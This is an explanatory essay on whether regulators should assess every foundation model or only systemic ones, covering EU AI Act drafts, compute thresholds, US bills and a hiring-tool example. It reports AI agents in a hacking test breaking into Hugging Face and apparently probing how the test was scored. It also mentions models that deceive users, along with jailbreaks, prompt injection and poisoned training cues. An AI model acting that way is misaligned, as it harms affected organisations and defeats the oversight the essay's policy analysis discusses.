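# Should every foundation model face regulatory assessment, or only the systemic ones?

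## Foundation models and what it means to assess one

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, by its developer or by others. The most familiar kind is the large language model, which learns to produce text and computer code from very large collections of both. One such model can draft letters for a town council, screen job applicants and write payroll software. Its developer did not build it specifically for any of these tasks, and may never learn that a customer is using it for one of them.

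A government that wants a foundation model examined for risks has to decide who should examine it and when. The developer could test the model before release, with no particular use in mind. A firm that builds hiring software on the model could test that software, and an employer who buys the software could check how it ranks real candidates. These tests would reveal different risks. Testing the hiring software might show that it marks down people with career gaps, but would probably not show that the underlying model can help someone break into a computer network.

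According to Carey's *Regulating Uncertainty* (2025), the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, well over a year before ChatGPT appeared, and negotiators turned to the models underneath such products only after ChatGPT appeared. They settled on the term "general-purpose AI model", which means roughly the same as "foundation model". The law covers both the models and their uses, but on different timetables. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that providers of general-purpose models have had to document them since August 2025, whereas the requirements for recruitment systems start only on 2 December 2027.

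### Models, systems and the people who handle them

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a design that determines how those numbers turn an input into an output. Training sets the numbers. To make a model useful, someone has to add at least an interface, and usually also standing instructions, filters and connections to other software. The resulting product is an AI system. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that contains GPT models. European Commission guidance counts the interface as a component of the system, so an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks in several steps with little supervision) will usually be a system with a general-purpose model inside it.

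The rest of this discussion depends on three roles. The provider develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether or not it charges. The deployer, such as a bank or hospital, uses an AI system in its own work. Both terms follow the AI Act's definitions, given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. Often there is also a downstream developer between the two, which modifies someone else's model or builds a product on it. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) divides downstream developers into fine-tuners, who train an existing model further on specialised data, and integrators, who embed a model in a finished product and decide its purpose.

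In the hiring case, a laboratory trains the model and is its provider. A software firm embeds the model in a screening tool, which makes the firm both a downstream developer and the provider of that tool. The employer is the deployer. Each knows something the others do not. The laboratory knows what went into the training, the employer sees the applicants, and the software firm depends on what the laboratory chooses or is obliged to tell it. One large company can fill all these roles.

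Suppose the software firm also trains the model further on a million old job applications. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the firm becomes the provider of the modified model, and so responsible for it, only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicator, the Commission looks at whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. It expects that few modifications currently reach that threshold. A firm that adapts a model in the ordinary way will therefore be responsible for its product, while the original developer remains responsible for the model.

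Providers also differ in how they release a model. Many keep the parameters on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others release an open-weight model, publishing the parameters so that anyone can download, run and modify it. The difference matters for when to examine a model, because a provider that discovers a danger after release can restrict a model on its own servers but cannot recall copies that others have already downloaded.

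### Training compute

Several of the laws and bills in this field sort models by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. For a language model in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the usual estimate is

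C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). The 6 comes from counting operations. Each parameter takes part in about two of them, a multiplication and an addition, when the model processes a token, and in about four more when the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameters.

The Commission's guidelines work through the sum for a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

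6 × (3.8 × 10⁹) × (3.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP

Training compute depends on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. Another model in the guidelines has only 600 million parameters, but its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens. That took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice as much as the model six times its size.

A provider can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying together the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. The guidelines give the example of an image generator that took 200,000 hours of chip time. At a peak of 300 trillion operations a second and 50% utilisation, that comes to about 10²³ FLOP. The Commission accepts either method, provided the estimate is, in the provider's best judgement, accurate to within 30%.

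The Commission treats training compute above 10²³ FLOP, combined with the ability to generate language or turn text into images or video, as a sign that a model is general-purpose. A model that can only transcribe speech stays outside the category even at 10²⁴ FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. A model with about 110 billion parameters would reach that threshold after training on about 15 trillion tokens. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would cover only developers that train models above 10²⁶ operations.

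### Documentation, self-assessment, audit and approval

People who disagree about "regulating" foundation models often have different duties in mind. Four duties come up repeatedly, and they place very different burdens on a developer.

The lightest requirement is documentation. The provider writes down facts about the model and gives them to the public, a customer or a regulator. Most of the AI Act's baseline duties are of this kind. A provider has to keep technical documentation that the regulator can request, inform developers who build on the model, publish a summary of the training content and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Only the summary has to be public. The technical documentation must include the results of the model's evaluation, so it overlaps a little with assessment. But documentation alone is not assessment, because a duty to record tests is much weaker than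 a duty to look for the model's risks and show what was found.

Self-assessment is a stronger duty, which requires the provider to evaluate its own model. The AI Act imposes it on providers of systemic-risk models, who must then reduce the risks they find. Some American states have moved in the same direction. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, incident reporting and safety frameworks, which are developers' written plans for finding and managing severe risks. The weakness of self-assessment is that the provider has an interest in the result and may also have chosen the tests.

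In an outside audit, a third party does the assessment. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that the FRONTIER Act would require companies that train the most capable models to submit to review by independent verification organisations, as well as publish information, write risk plans and report incidents. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for this arrangement, explains that the government would license the verifiers and could revoke a licence if a verifier's work proved poor. The models themselves would not need a licence.

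Under prior approval, a model stays off the market until an authority approves it, as a new medicine does in most countries. The AI Act does not require prior approval for general-purpose models, though providers must notify the Commission of those with systemic risk. *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) describes a planned US government review before release that would be voluntary, at least in name.

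Several American proposals contain a power to block a model, which differs from prior approval. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on one such draft in September 2026. Another proposal comes from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, it would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damages, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Under prior approval, the developer has to make the case for a model, which stays unreleased if the authority does nothing. A blocking power lets the developer release the model and leaves the government to make the case against it.

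Because the duties are so different, an argument against prior approval need not apply to documentation. A critic might object that an agency would take months to decide, that its officials could not judge a model competently, and that they would end up choosing which companies may compete. Even if true, these objections don't justify withholding information about a model from a downstream developer who is building on it, because the model's developer can hand over a document without waiting for anyone's permission.

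Some objections apply to several duties. If nobody can yet measure a model's risks reliably, then self-assessments, audits and approvals all rest on poor tests, and the Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that outside evaluators' methods may at first be inconsistent. A provider can still state what data it used. Trade secrecy is a reason not to publish a model's details, but a much weaker reason not to show them to an auditor in confidence. So a person can consistently favour one of these duties and oppose another, as companies already do. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that in September 2026 OpenAI supported the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act without endorsing the whole bill.

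### Two meanings of "regardless of use"

The proposal to assess foundation models regardless of use is ambiguous. It can mean that the duty applies to the model rather than its application, so a provider cannot avoid assessment by selling the model for a harmless purpose. It can also mean that every model must be assessed, whatever its size.

Suppose a small model, trained with 2 × 10²³ FLOP, is part of a screening tool that thousands of employers use, and a very large one, trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is sold only as a writing aid. A rule based on use would require an assessment of the screening tool but not of the writing aid. A rule covering only systemic models would require an assessment of the large model, even though its only current use is mild, but not of the small one. A rule covering every foundation model would require assessments of both models.

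A systemic-only rule therefore applies to the models it covers regardless of how they are used, but it does not cover every model. The AI Act, for example, requires documentation for general-purpose models of any size within its scope, but risk assessment only for those in its upper tier.

The two meanings also need different evidence. Evidence that a model can be dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it is a reason to assess models as well as products. It leaves open which smaller models should be assessed, which depends on what they can do and what assessing them would cost.

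### Four candidate triggers

A trigger is the fact that brings a model, a use or a company under a legal duty. Lawmakers can choose the trigger and the duty separately. They could, for example, require only documentation for a hiring tool, or prior approval for every model. The debate is mainly about four triggers.

| Trigger | What sets off the duty | Who mainly carries it | The model that drafts letters, screens applicants and writes software |
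|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Someone offers or uses an AI system for a purpose that the law lists | The system's provider and its deployer | Assessment of the screening tool, if the law lists hiring |
| Every model | A provider places a foundation model on the market | The model's provider | Assessment of the model, whatever its size |
| Systemic models | A model passes a line of capability, impact or training compute | The model's provider | Assessment of the model, if it passes the line |
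| Large developers | A developer passes a line of revenue or research spending | The company | Assessment, if the company passes the line |

Lawmakers can also combine them. The FRONTIER Act pairs its compute threshold with requirements that vary with the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The AI Act regulates the uses of AI systems as well as the models, so its rules for hiring would still cover the screening tool even though the small model inside it would not be assessed as a model.

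## Assessing uses instead of models

The AI Act began as a law about uses. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (April 2021) sorted uses of AI into four levels of risk: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. The Commission wanted to ban the worst uses, require an assessment of high-risk systems, and ask little or nothing of the rest beyond a notice to users. The draft's *Explanatory Memorandum* defends this as proportionate, because it would put a regulatory burden on a business only if its system was likely to pose high risks to safety or fundamental rights.

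### How the 2021 proposal worked

Classification started from a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its provider described in the instructions, sales material and technical documents. If that purpose appeared on a list of high-risk uses, the system was high-risk. The list covered areas such as education, credit, policing and employment. The employment entries included tools for advertising vacancies and screening applicants. A separate route covered AI in products that already had their own safety rules, such as machinery and medical devices.

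The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a working draft from November that reproduces most of the Commission's articles, sets out the duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems. The provider had to meet requirements on data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Before selling the system, it had to check that it met them, a step called a conformity assessment. The provider would usually do this check itself, and an outside body had to take part only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. The provider then had to sign a declaration, register the system in a public database, monitor it after sale and report serious incidents within 15 days of learning of them. Deployers had lighter duties, mainly to follow the instructions, monitor the system's performance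 and keep records.

This works well for the software firm with the screening tool. The firm advertises the tool as a way to rank applicants, so its purpose is clear, and recruitment is on the list. The firm would need an assessment whether the tool ran on a large language model or a much simpler statistical one. That seems right, since a rejected applicant is no better off if the software was simple. Another firm that used the same language model to write birthday cards would not need an assessment.

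### A model with no intended purpose

The proposal assumed that someone had stated a system's purpose. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, criticise how heavily it relied on that stated purpose. A laboratory that sells access to a language model can truthfully describe it as a tool for producing text, which is not on the list of high-risk uses. The laboratory therefore has no high-risk system to assess, even if it suspects that hundreds of its customers are using the model to screen job applicants.

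The Council, where member states' governments negotiate and vote on EU laws, took up the problem within months. Its first response, a draft from November 2021, made the gap explicit. The draft treated a general-purpose system as having no intended purpose, so putting one on the market would not by itself create any duties under the Act. Whoever gave the system a listed purpose would become the provider of the resulting system and take on all of a provider's duties. The software firm would therefore be responsible for the screening tool, and the laboratory would not have to assess anything.

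The new article also applied to anyone who used a general-purpose system for a listed purpose. On a plain reading, an employer who pasted job applications into a chatbot and asked it to rank them would have become the provider of a high-risk system and had to complete a conformity assessment, despite knowing less about the model than anyone else involved. The draft offered only a recital (an explanatory passage that creates no duty) under which the provider of the general-purpose system "should cooperate, as appropriate".

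A commenter in the online discussion *How do they define general purpose AI systems?* objected that the change would let companies avoid assessing the systems that most needed it. The one advantage the commenter saw was that lawmakers could later use the separate article to set requirements for general-purpose systems without burdening other low-risk software.

In 2022, France, which then chaired the Council, drafted new articles on general-purpose systems in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). According to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, French EU Council Presidency defines requirements for general purpose systems*, its definition of such systems included open-source software, and national officials debated it on 17 May. The Council settled its position that December. The European Commission's *Council of EU*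 explains that certain requirements for high-risk systems would also apply to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission adopted an implementing act, a piece of secondary legislation specifying how they should apply.

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), a later negotiating note, describes the 2022 rule as covering general-purpose systems that "may be used in high-risk AI systems". A provider can hardly deny that this describes almost any competent language model, since such a model can read a job application, a loan request or a school essay.

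So the Council had tried both of the obvious assumptions about a tool whose maker has not chosen its use. In 2021 it assumed no use at all, which exempted every general-purpose system. In 2022 it assumed that a system might end up in any high-risk use it was capable of, so the rules covered nearly every capable system. I think the 2022 version could fairly be called a rule about models, although it was still written in terms of uses.

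Industry objected to this widening. On 27 September 2022 BSA (2022), a trade association of business software companies, led ten associations in asking the EU to keep general-purpose AI out of the Act. They argued that including it would overturn the risk-based approach, place "virtually impossible" and retroactive obligations on low-risk AI, hurt open-source development in Europe, and slow the adoption of AI. Companies that sell general-purpose tools gain if the duties fall on their customers, so the statement deserves some caution. But the complaint about impossibility has substance, because a laboratory cannot describe the human oversight in a hiring tool that somebody else has yet to build.

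The statement does not seem to have changed the Council's position. Open Future's *The Council adopts common position on the AI Act* reports that the provisions were unchanged from a late September draft. The European Parliament, however, chose in 2023 to put requirements on foundation models themselves.

### The argument for leaving models alone

Opponents of model-level assessment have a more general argument, which does not depend on the wording of any European draft. It goes roughly like this:

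1. A model harms nobody until someone uses it.
2. How serious the harm is depends on the setting.
3. Nobody can make a general-purpose tool safe in advance.
4. The law already forbids many of the harms.

Lawmakers should therefore deal with harmful uses and leave the models alone. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, an essay on the site of the research group fast.ai, defends most of these steps. Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, relies mainly on existing law. Perault wrote it for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has a financial stake in how governments regulate them. Both also claim that rules on models burden start-ups, which is a separate question about cost.

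The argument supports two different policies. The Commission's 2021 proposal required an assessment before anyone sold a high-risk system, while Perault mostly wants prosecutors to enforce existing law after someone has done harm. If existing law were enough, the screening tool would not need an assessment either.

### Whether harm begins with use

Howard argues that developing a model cannot be a harmful activity because a model is a mathematical function. It takes in numbers and returns other numbers, and nothing happens in the world until someone connects it to a system that can act. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), the white paper he was replying to, held that developers should test models before deployment because new capabilities can appear unpredictably, an argument Howard calls a non sequitur.

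The claim is true if "use" means running the model at all, but false if it means putting the model into a product for customers. The broader meaning gives little reason to assess uses instead of models, because developers run their models constantly, in tests and in their own business.

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data for other developers. OpenAI was running the agents in a test of hacking ability, and no customer had chosen a use for them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

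A list of high-risk uses would probably not have covered this. The 2021 Council draft even stated that the Act should not apply to systems used solely for research and development. An advocate of use-based rules could, and perhaps should, add "testing dangerous capabilities" to the list. But the developer would then need an assessment before any product existed, because of what its model might be able to do, and that is very close to assessing the model.

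EU law is currently unclear on whether it covers unreleased models. The Council of the EU's 2023 negotiating note left research, development and prototyping before release out of its definition of a general-purpose AI model, and the adopted Act has a similar exclusion. But the Act also requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks that stem from developing them, which the 2023 draft did not mention. One could read this as covering only models that eventually reach the European market, or as covering the whole development of a model headed there. Whether the Act covers a model that a company permanently keeps for its own use is even less clear.

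The same uncertainty affects the duty to report serious incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* discusses a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems (a public library of software packages) and a break-in the following month at a health portal run by the Australian government. OpenAI left the RubyGems incident unreported, and has not disclosed whether it told the EU's AI Office about the portal. LawAI suggests that doubt about the scope of the duty may partly explain this.

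A harm can also appear at a later stage than its cause. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a tendency to deceive, if a model has one, would form during training. It might show itself only when a customer uses the model, and the customer would have little ability to detect it. If the model were deceiving that customer, a rule making the customer responsible would be an odd remedy.

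### Whether the setting decides how bad the harm is

For many harms, the setting matters most. A model that misreads dates does far more damage in a hospital than in a quiz game. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, takes this view in *Smart AI Policy Means Examing Its Real Harms and Benefits*, which urges lawmakers to look at the effects of a particular use by a particular entity. A laboratory testing its model without a particular hospital in mind would struggle to decide how many date errors are acceptable.

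Some dangers vary much less with the setting. If a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks, a customer who bought it as a writing aid may be able to use it for that too. An assessor can learn very little about this risk from the seller's stated purpose.

When many products share a model, failures in different settings are also no longer independent. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe several ways to attack a widely used system. In a jailbreak, a user gets around the safeguards. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read. Someone could also plant text in the training data so that the model misbehaves when a particular cue later appears. Any of these attacks could make many systems fail at once.

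Suppose 2,000 products use one model and each provider assesses its own. If every provider tests for the same planted cue, they run the same test 2,000 times. More likely, none of them looks for it, since each sees only its own product and the flaw is not specific to any. Even a provider that finds the cue cannot remove it from the model. The provider can filter inputs or switch suppliers, but the other 1,999 products remain exposed unless it tells someone. One examination by the laboratory could be cheaper and more useful here, though it would not show whether a particular hospital used the model sensibly.

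### Whether a general tool can be made safe in advance

Howard compares foundation models to computers and pens. Nobody can build a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat, and he thinks the same is true of a general-purpose model. The only way to prevent misuse would be to deny people the full model and give them a narrow, controlled service instead.

A related article in Fortune (2026) argues that regulation based on testing capabilities would have to anticipate every harmful task, every tool the model might be given and every context in which it might run. It questions how a tester could predict what a system will do with a tool that did not exist at the time of the test. It recommends continuous real-world evaluation instead of a one-time certificate.

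These are good arguments against a certificate of safety but much weaker ones against assessment, because a test can find a danger without proving that there are no others. If a laboratory discovers before release that its model gives working instructions for breaking into a common type of server, it has learned something useful, even though it has not tested every server or tool. The need for continued monitoring is a reason to test again after release, but hardly a reason to skip the first test, particularly for an open-weight model, which the developer cannot take back.

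Regulating uses still requires foresight, because lawmakers have to list them. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect future uses of the most capable models to be very hard to predict, especially for legislators who are generalists. The 2021 Council draft would have had the Commission review the high-risk list every 24 months, but ChatGPT appeared about a year after that draft. Testers can miss uses too, but they can usually correct the mistake faster than legislators can.

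Perault makes the comparison with a hammer, saying that the law punishes a person who attacks someone with one but has no separate regime for how manufacturers make hammers. In the EU this is only partly true. General product safety law requires consumer goods to be safe, so a manufacturer may not sell hammers whose heads fly off, and the 2021 Council draft named that law as a safety net for AI systems outside the high-risk list. Buyers can also see almost everything that matters about a hammer, whereas they cannot work out what a language model will do by looking at its parameters.

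For the gravest dangers, Howard's alternative is to guard the places where misuse would do damage. If someone could use a benchtop DNA printer to make a dangerous pathogen, the government could secure the printers. He would also require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure, and in some cases to undergo safety checks and audits first. These measures seem worth taking however models themselves are regulated. But guarding targets depends on knowing what they are, and Howard admits that securing every such printer would be a big job. For hacking, the list of targets is nearly endless because almost every organisation has a network.

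### Whether existing law is enough

Perault notes that fraud, civil rights violations and unfair trade practices are illegal whether or not the wrongdoer used AI. For example, an employer's use of software does not excuse discrimination. Older laws for specific sectors also apply to AI. Tech Policy Press' *The US Must Prioritize Use Case AI Regulation* gives the example of HIPAA, the American health privacy law, which predates the wide use of algorithms in medicine and still governs how AI tools handle patient data.

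This is correct as far as it goes, and it is a reason not to write a new AI offence for every old crime. But a law against discrimination helps a rejected applicant only if somebody notices the discrimination, and an applicant normally sees only their own rejection, not the other four hundred decisions. Perault accepts that prosecutors may need technical training and that agencies may need to share information. An assessment would also give them a record of what the provider tested and found before the harm occurred.

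Liability also works best when there is an identifiable wrongdoer who can pay. It is less effective against very large harms, or harms that no person intended. In the Hugging Face case, existing law presumably forbids this kind of break-in, but the law is written for people, and the immediate actors were software agents in a test.

### Whether use-based rules are lighter

People who favour use-based rules often present them as the lighter option. Ball and Ramakrishnan dispute this, citing HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until mid-March 2025. By their count, proposals with the same basic framework had appeared in at least a dozen American states.

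HB 1709 would have required developers, distributors and users of AI systems to write risk management plans and impact assessments for systems that made decisions with a "material impact" on a consumer's access to services such as banking and health care, or to opportunities such as jobs. The difficulty was the bill's definition of a decision, which included smaller choices along the way that could materially affect the outcome.

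Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a small business that advertises a job on social media. The platform's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement, and someone who never sees it cannot apply. On their reading, the business might plausibly have to complete an impact assessment for posting the advertisement. It could conceivably also have to complete one for using a language model to draft the job description, if the draft differed meaningfully from what the business would have written unaided.

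By their own account, the bill's rules for users did not cover companies that the federal Small Business Administration classes as small. The business in the example would probably have been exempt, so the example needs a larger employer. They are also arguing for a rival approach, in which the law regulates large AI companies, and their point rests on how a court might conceivably have interpreted a bill that had not become law. A narrower definition would remove much of the problem. The 2021 European list also covered advertising vacancies, but it put most of the work on the seller of the advertising system, not on the firm with a vacancy.

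Still, their general point about numbers holds. The total burden of a rule is roughly the number of organisations under it multiplied by the burden on each. To use invented figures, if 50,000 employers each spent 20 hours on an impact assessment, they would spend a million hours in total. A laboratory could employ 500 people full time for a year to assess one model and still use fewer hours, though the two assessments would answer different questions. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that many employers could not answer technical questions about how a system works, and that some would avoid AI altogether or let only senior management approve it.

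*Regulating the Tool or the Trouble*, a survey of US state AI bills by the International Center for Law & Economics, found that most of the legislative activity does not regulate how developers build AI systems. A legislature that declines to regulate models may therefore still impose a lot of paperwork.

### What each party can check in the hiring case

The screening tool shows how the work might be divided. Suppose its underlying model tends to mark down applicants with career gaps.

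The employer has data on its real applicants and their outcomes. If the tool shortlists 60 of 300 applicants without a gap (20%) but only 6 of 100 with one (6%), the employer has good reason to investigate. A small employer might have only five applicants with a gap. Even a fair tool that shortlists 20% of everyone would reject all five about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so this employer could learn almost nothing from its own figures. It can still check whether its managers read the applications or simply accept the ranking.

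The software firm can run a cleaner test by copying a thousand applications, adding only a two-year gap to each copy, and comparing the scores. If the copies score lower, the gap is the cause. The firm could then remove dates before applications reach the model, rewrite the model's instructions, or try a different model. It may also be able to pool results from many employers, which solves the problem of small numbers. The software firm is the best placed of the three to deal with this flaw, and the 2021 proposal was right to give it the main duty.

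The laboratory does not have the applicants' data, but it can search the training data, find out whether the model treats career gaps the same way in other tasks, and retrain the model. It can also warn every customer at once.

A different flaw would arise if someone planted text in the training data so that any application containing a certain rare phrase got a high score. The employer would almost certainly never notice. The software firm's paired test would miss it too, because the firm would have to guess the phrase to test for it. The laboratory would have a better chance because it has the data and the parameters, but it might also fail.

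Under the Council's 2021 draft, the software firm would have been legally responsible for both flaws. It could have dealt with the career-gap flaw itself. To deal with the planted phrase, it would have had to ask the laboratory what was in the training data, and the laboratory would have had no binding duty to answer. Howard opposes model-level safety rules but supports disclosure duties, so that people who use models have the information they need.

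## Assessing every foundation model

Under the universal position, anyone who develops a foundation model and puts it on the market must assess it, whatever its size and whatever customers do with it. In the hiring case, the laboratory would have to examine its training data before any software firm asked about planted phrases. The developer of a much smaller model with forty users, none of them in recruitment, would have to do the same.

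In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of "General Purpose AI"*, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) urged the EU to regulate general-purpose AI from the start of development. The AI Now Institute, an American research institute, released the brief in April 2023, and 57 institutions and individuals signed it, according to the Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*. Two months later, the European Parliament voted for a legal text with a similar aim.

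### What Article 28b required

That text was Article 28b of the AI Act amendments that the European Parliament (2024) adopted on 14 June 2023 and published the following January. The amendments passed by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* page. They were a negotiating position, and Article 28b never became law in that form.

Article 28b required providers to comply before putting a foundation model on the market, whether they sold it alone or inside a product, ran it as an online service, or gave it away under an open-source licence. The article set no minimum model size. PYMNTS's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models* paraphrases the definition of a foundation model as one that is trained extensively on broad data, designed for general outputs, and adaptable to many specific tasks.

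The provider's main duty was to show, through design, testing and analysis, that it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It also had to document the risks it could not remove. The duty applied regardless of who the provider's customers were, so a laboratory with no customers in recruitment would still have had to comply.

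The rule on data was just as broad. A provider could train only on datasets it had put under data governance, which included checking whether the sources were suitable, looking for possible biases and taking steps against them.

The model also had to reach "appropriate" levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety, cybersecurity and corrigibility (roughly, how readily people can correct it). Article 28b did not define an appropriate level, but it required the provider to check these qualities through evaluation, documented analysis and extensive testing. It mentioned independent experts twice, both times as an example of a suitable method. A provider that could defend its own methods might therefore not have needed independent experts, so the requirement was closer to self-assessment than to an outside audit. According to a recital, this was because expertise was lacking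 and methods for third-party audits were still under development.

The provider also had to write documentation and instructions for downstream developers, keep the documentation for ten years, run a quality management system and register the model in a public EU database. It had to make energy use measurable and, once technical standards existed, reduce it. Providers of models for generative AI also had to ensure that people knew they were dealing with AI, build safeguards against illegal content, and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in the training data.

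No authority had to approve the model. Parliament also wrote in a recital that these duties did not make foundation models high-risk systems. This partly answered BSA's objection that covering general-purpose AI would overturn an Act built around high-risk uses. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an analysis of the later political agreement, reports that the Commission had expected high-risk uses to make up only 5% to 15% of AI applications.

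### Why the developer should do it

Gebru and colleagues argue that firms further down the chain usually cannot see or interpret a model's training data or the gaps in its evaluation, but the original developer can. This is largely true even of open-weight models, since developers usually release the parameters without the training data.

The developer, though, does not know where its model will be used. Parliament accepted this in its amendments, which describe deployers as best placed to understand how a high-risk system will work in practice and whom it will affect, and would have required them to assess its impact on fundamental rights before using it. The developer's access to the data is a good reason to give it a particular part of the work, but does not establish whether a model with forty users needs that work at all.

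A universal duty does remove one way for providers to avoid regulation. Under the Council's 2022 position, the provider of a general-purpose system could avoid the high-risk requirements by excluding all high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Gebru and colleagues call this a dangerous loophole and compare it to the privacy notices that websites publish and few people read. The condition about misuse would have denied the exemption to a provider that knew recruiters were using its model, but it also gave providers a reason not to find out how their models were used. If the duty applies to anyone who offers a foundation model, a provider can't avoid it by writing a disclaimer or by staying ignorant of its customers.

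### Whether it is cheaper to fix a fault at the source

A model may memorise phone numbers and medical records from its training data and sometimes repeat them. Gebru and colleagues argue that such harms occur no matter how a downstream firm adapts the model, and that only changing the model itself can address them.

This is slightly overstated. A software firm can filter phone numbers out of a model's answers fairly easily. Filtering out someone's medical history is much harder, because the firm would have to recognise which sentences describe a real person. But some protection downstream is possible, so the comparison is partly about cost.

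Suppose, using invented figures, that the laboratory needs 3,000 hours to clean the data and retrain the model, while each downstream firm needs 30 hours to build a filter for its product. The laboratory's repair then takes less total work if more than 100 products use the model. With 2,000 products, the filters would take 60,000 hours, twenty times as long as the repair. With five products, they would take 150 hours, a twentieth as long.

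The argument from cost is therefore strong only for popular models. This weakens the case for assessing every model, since a rule limited to widely used models would capture most of the saving. The best reply is that nobody knows before release which models will become popular. This uncertainty matters most for open-weight models, which can spread through thousands of products after their developers have lost any practical way to repair the copies. Small models can also become popular, so a rule based only on size would miss some of the cases where a repair at the source saves the most.

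### Harms that do not need a large model

Small models can leak personal data, discriminate and produce illegal images. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* observes that smaller predecessors of GPT-4, a very large model for its time, had already shown most of the risks OpenAI listed for it. The list included bias, disinformation, privacy violations and help with weapons. The new risk was that GPT-4 could combine with other systems to get round its own safeguards. The paper also mentions that investigators found hundreds of exploitative images of children in a public dataset for training image generators.

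*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's training data and safety tuning determine whether it can generate sexual images of children. This may overstate their effect, since someone could train an open-weight model further after its release. But the developer decides what it releases, and it can check its images against known abuse material before training. How serious the harm is depends little on the model's size.

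Laws on privacy, discrimination and abuse images already apply, but a victim may never learn what happened. A more specific objection is that such harms call for particular tests. A legislature could require every developer of an image generator to screen its training images without also requiring the developer of a small translation model to analyse risks to democracy. Article 28b required every provider to consider every reasonably foreseeable risk. The assessment for the translation model might be short, but the provider would still have to carry it out and document it, whatever the cost to a small firm.

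A defender of Article 28b can reply that a list of required tests has the same weakness as a list of high-risk uses, and that developers often learn of new dangers before legislators do. That argument is fair for new dangers but less persuasive for memorised records and abuse images, which legislators have known about for years.

Leaving the methods of assessment open avoids bad tests but makes it unclear what a provider must do to comply. Gebru and colleagues concede that no stable standard of evaluation covers the range of harms, and warn that narrow benchmarks could make assessment superficial. They want an evaluation of bias to cover many protected characteristics and several kinds of bias, and to vary with the country and application. That is sensible advice for a laboratory with a large testing department, but a team of three people would struggle to know when it had done enough. A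 regulator would also struggle to tell a poor assessment from a modest but adequate one.

### What a contract does not secure

The Commission's original plan relied on contracts. According to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, the Commission expected firms building high-risk systems to get the information they needed from their suppliers, and it mostly had in mind narrow models for specific tasks. A small firm buying access to a leading language model may lack the bargaining power to get that information, because the supplier offers standard terms that the firm can only accept or reject.

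Parliament tried to correct this. Its text required foundation model providers to supply documentation and reasonable technical help when someone built their model into a high-risk system. Article 28a would have freed small firms and start-ups from unfair terms imposed by a supplier, such as one giving the supplier the sole right to decide whether its own information met the contract. A supplier that claimed a term had been negotiated would have had to prove it. Trade secrets would have remained protected.

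These are reasons for a duty to disclose, which even opponents of model-level assessment such as Howard support, but they do not obviously require an assessment. Disclosure is limited, however, by what the developer has looked for. If the software firm asks about planted phrases, the laboratory can truthfully answer that it has never checked, and the firm still does not know whether its tool is safe.

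### What became law

In December 2023, negotiators kept duties for models of every size but reserved risk assessment for the most capable ones. Article 53 of the AI Act contains the universal duties, and the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes them.

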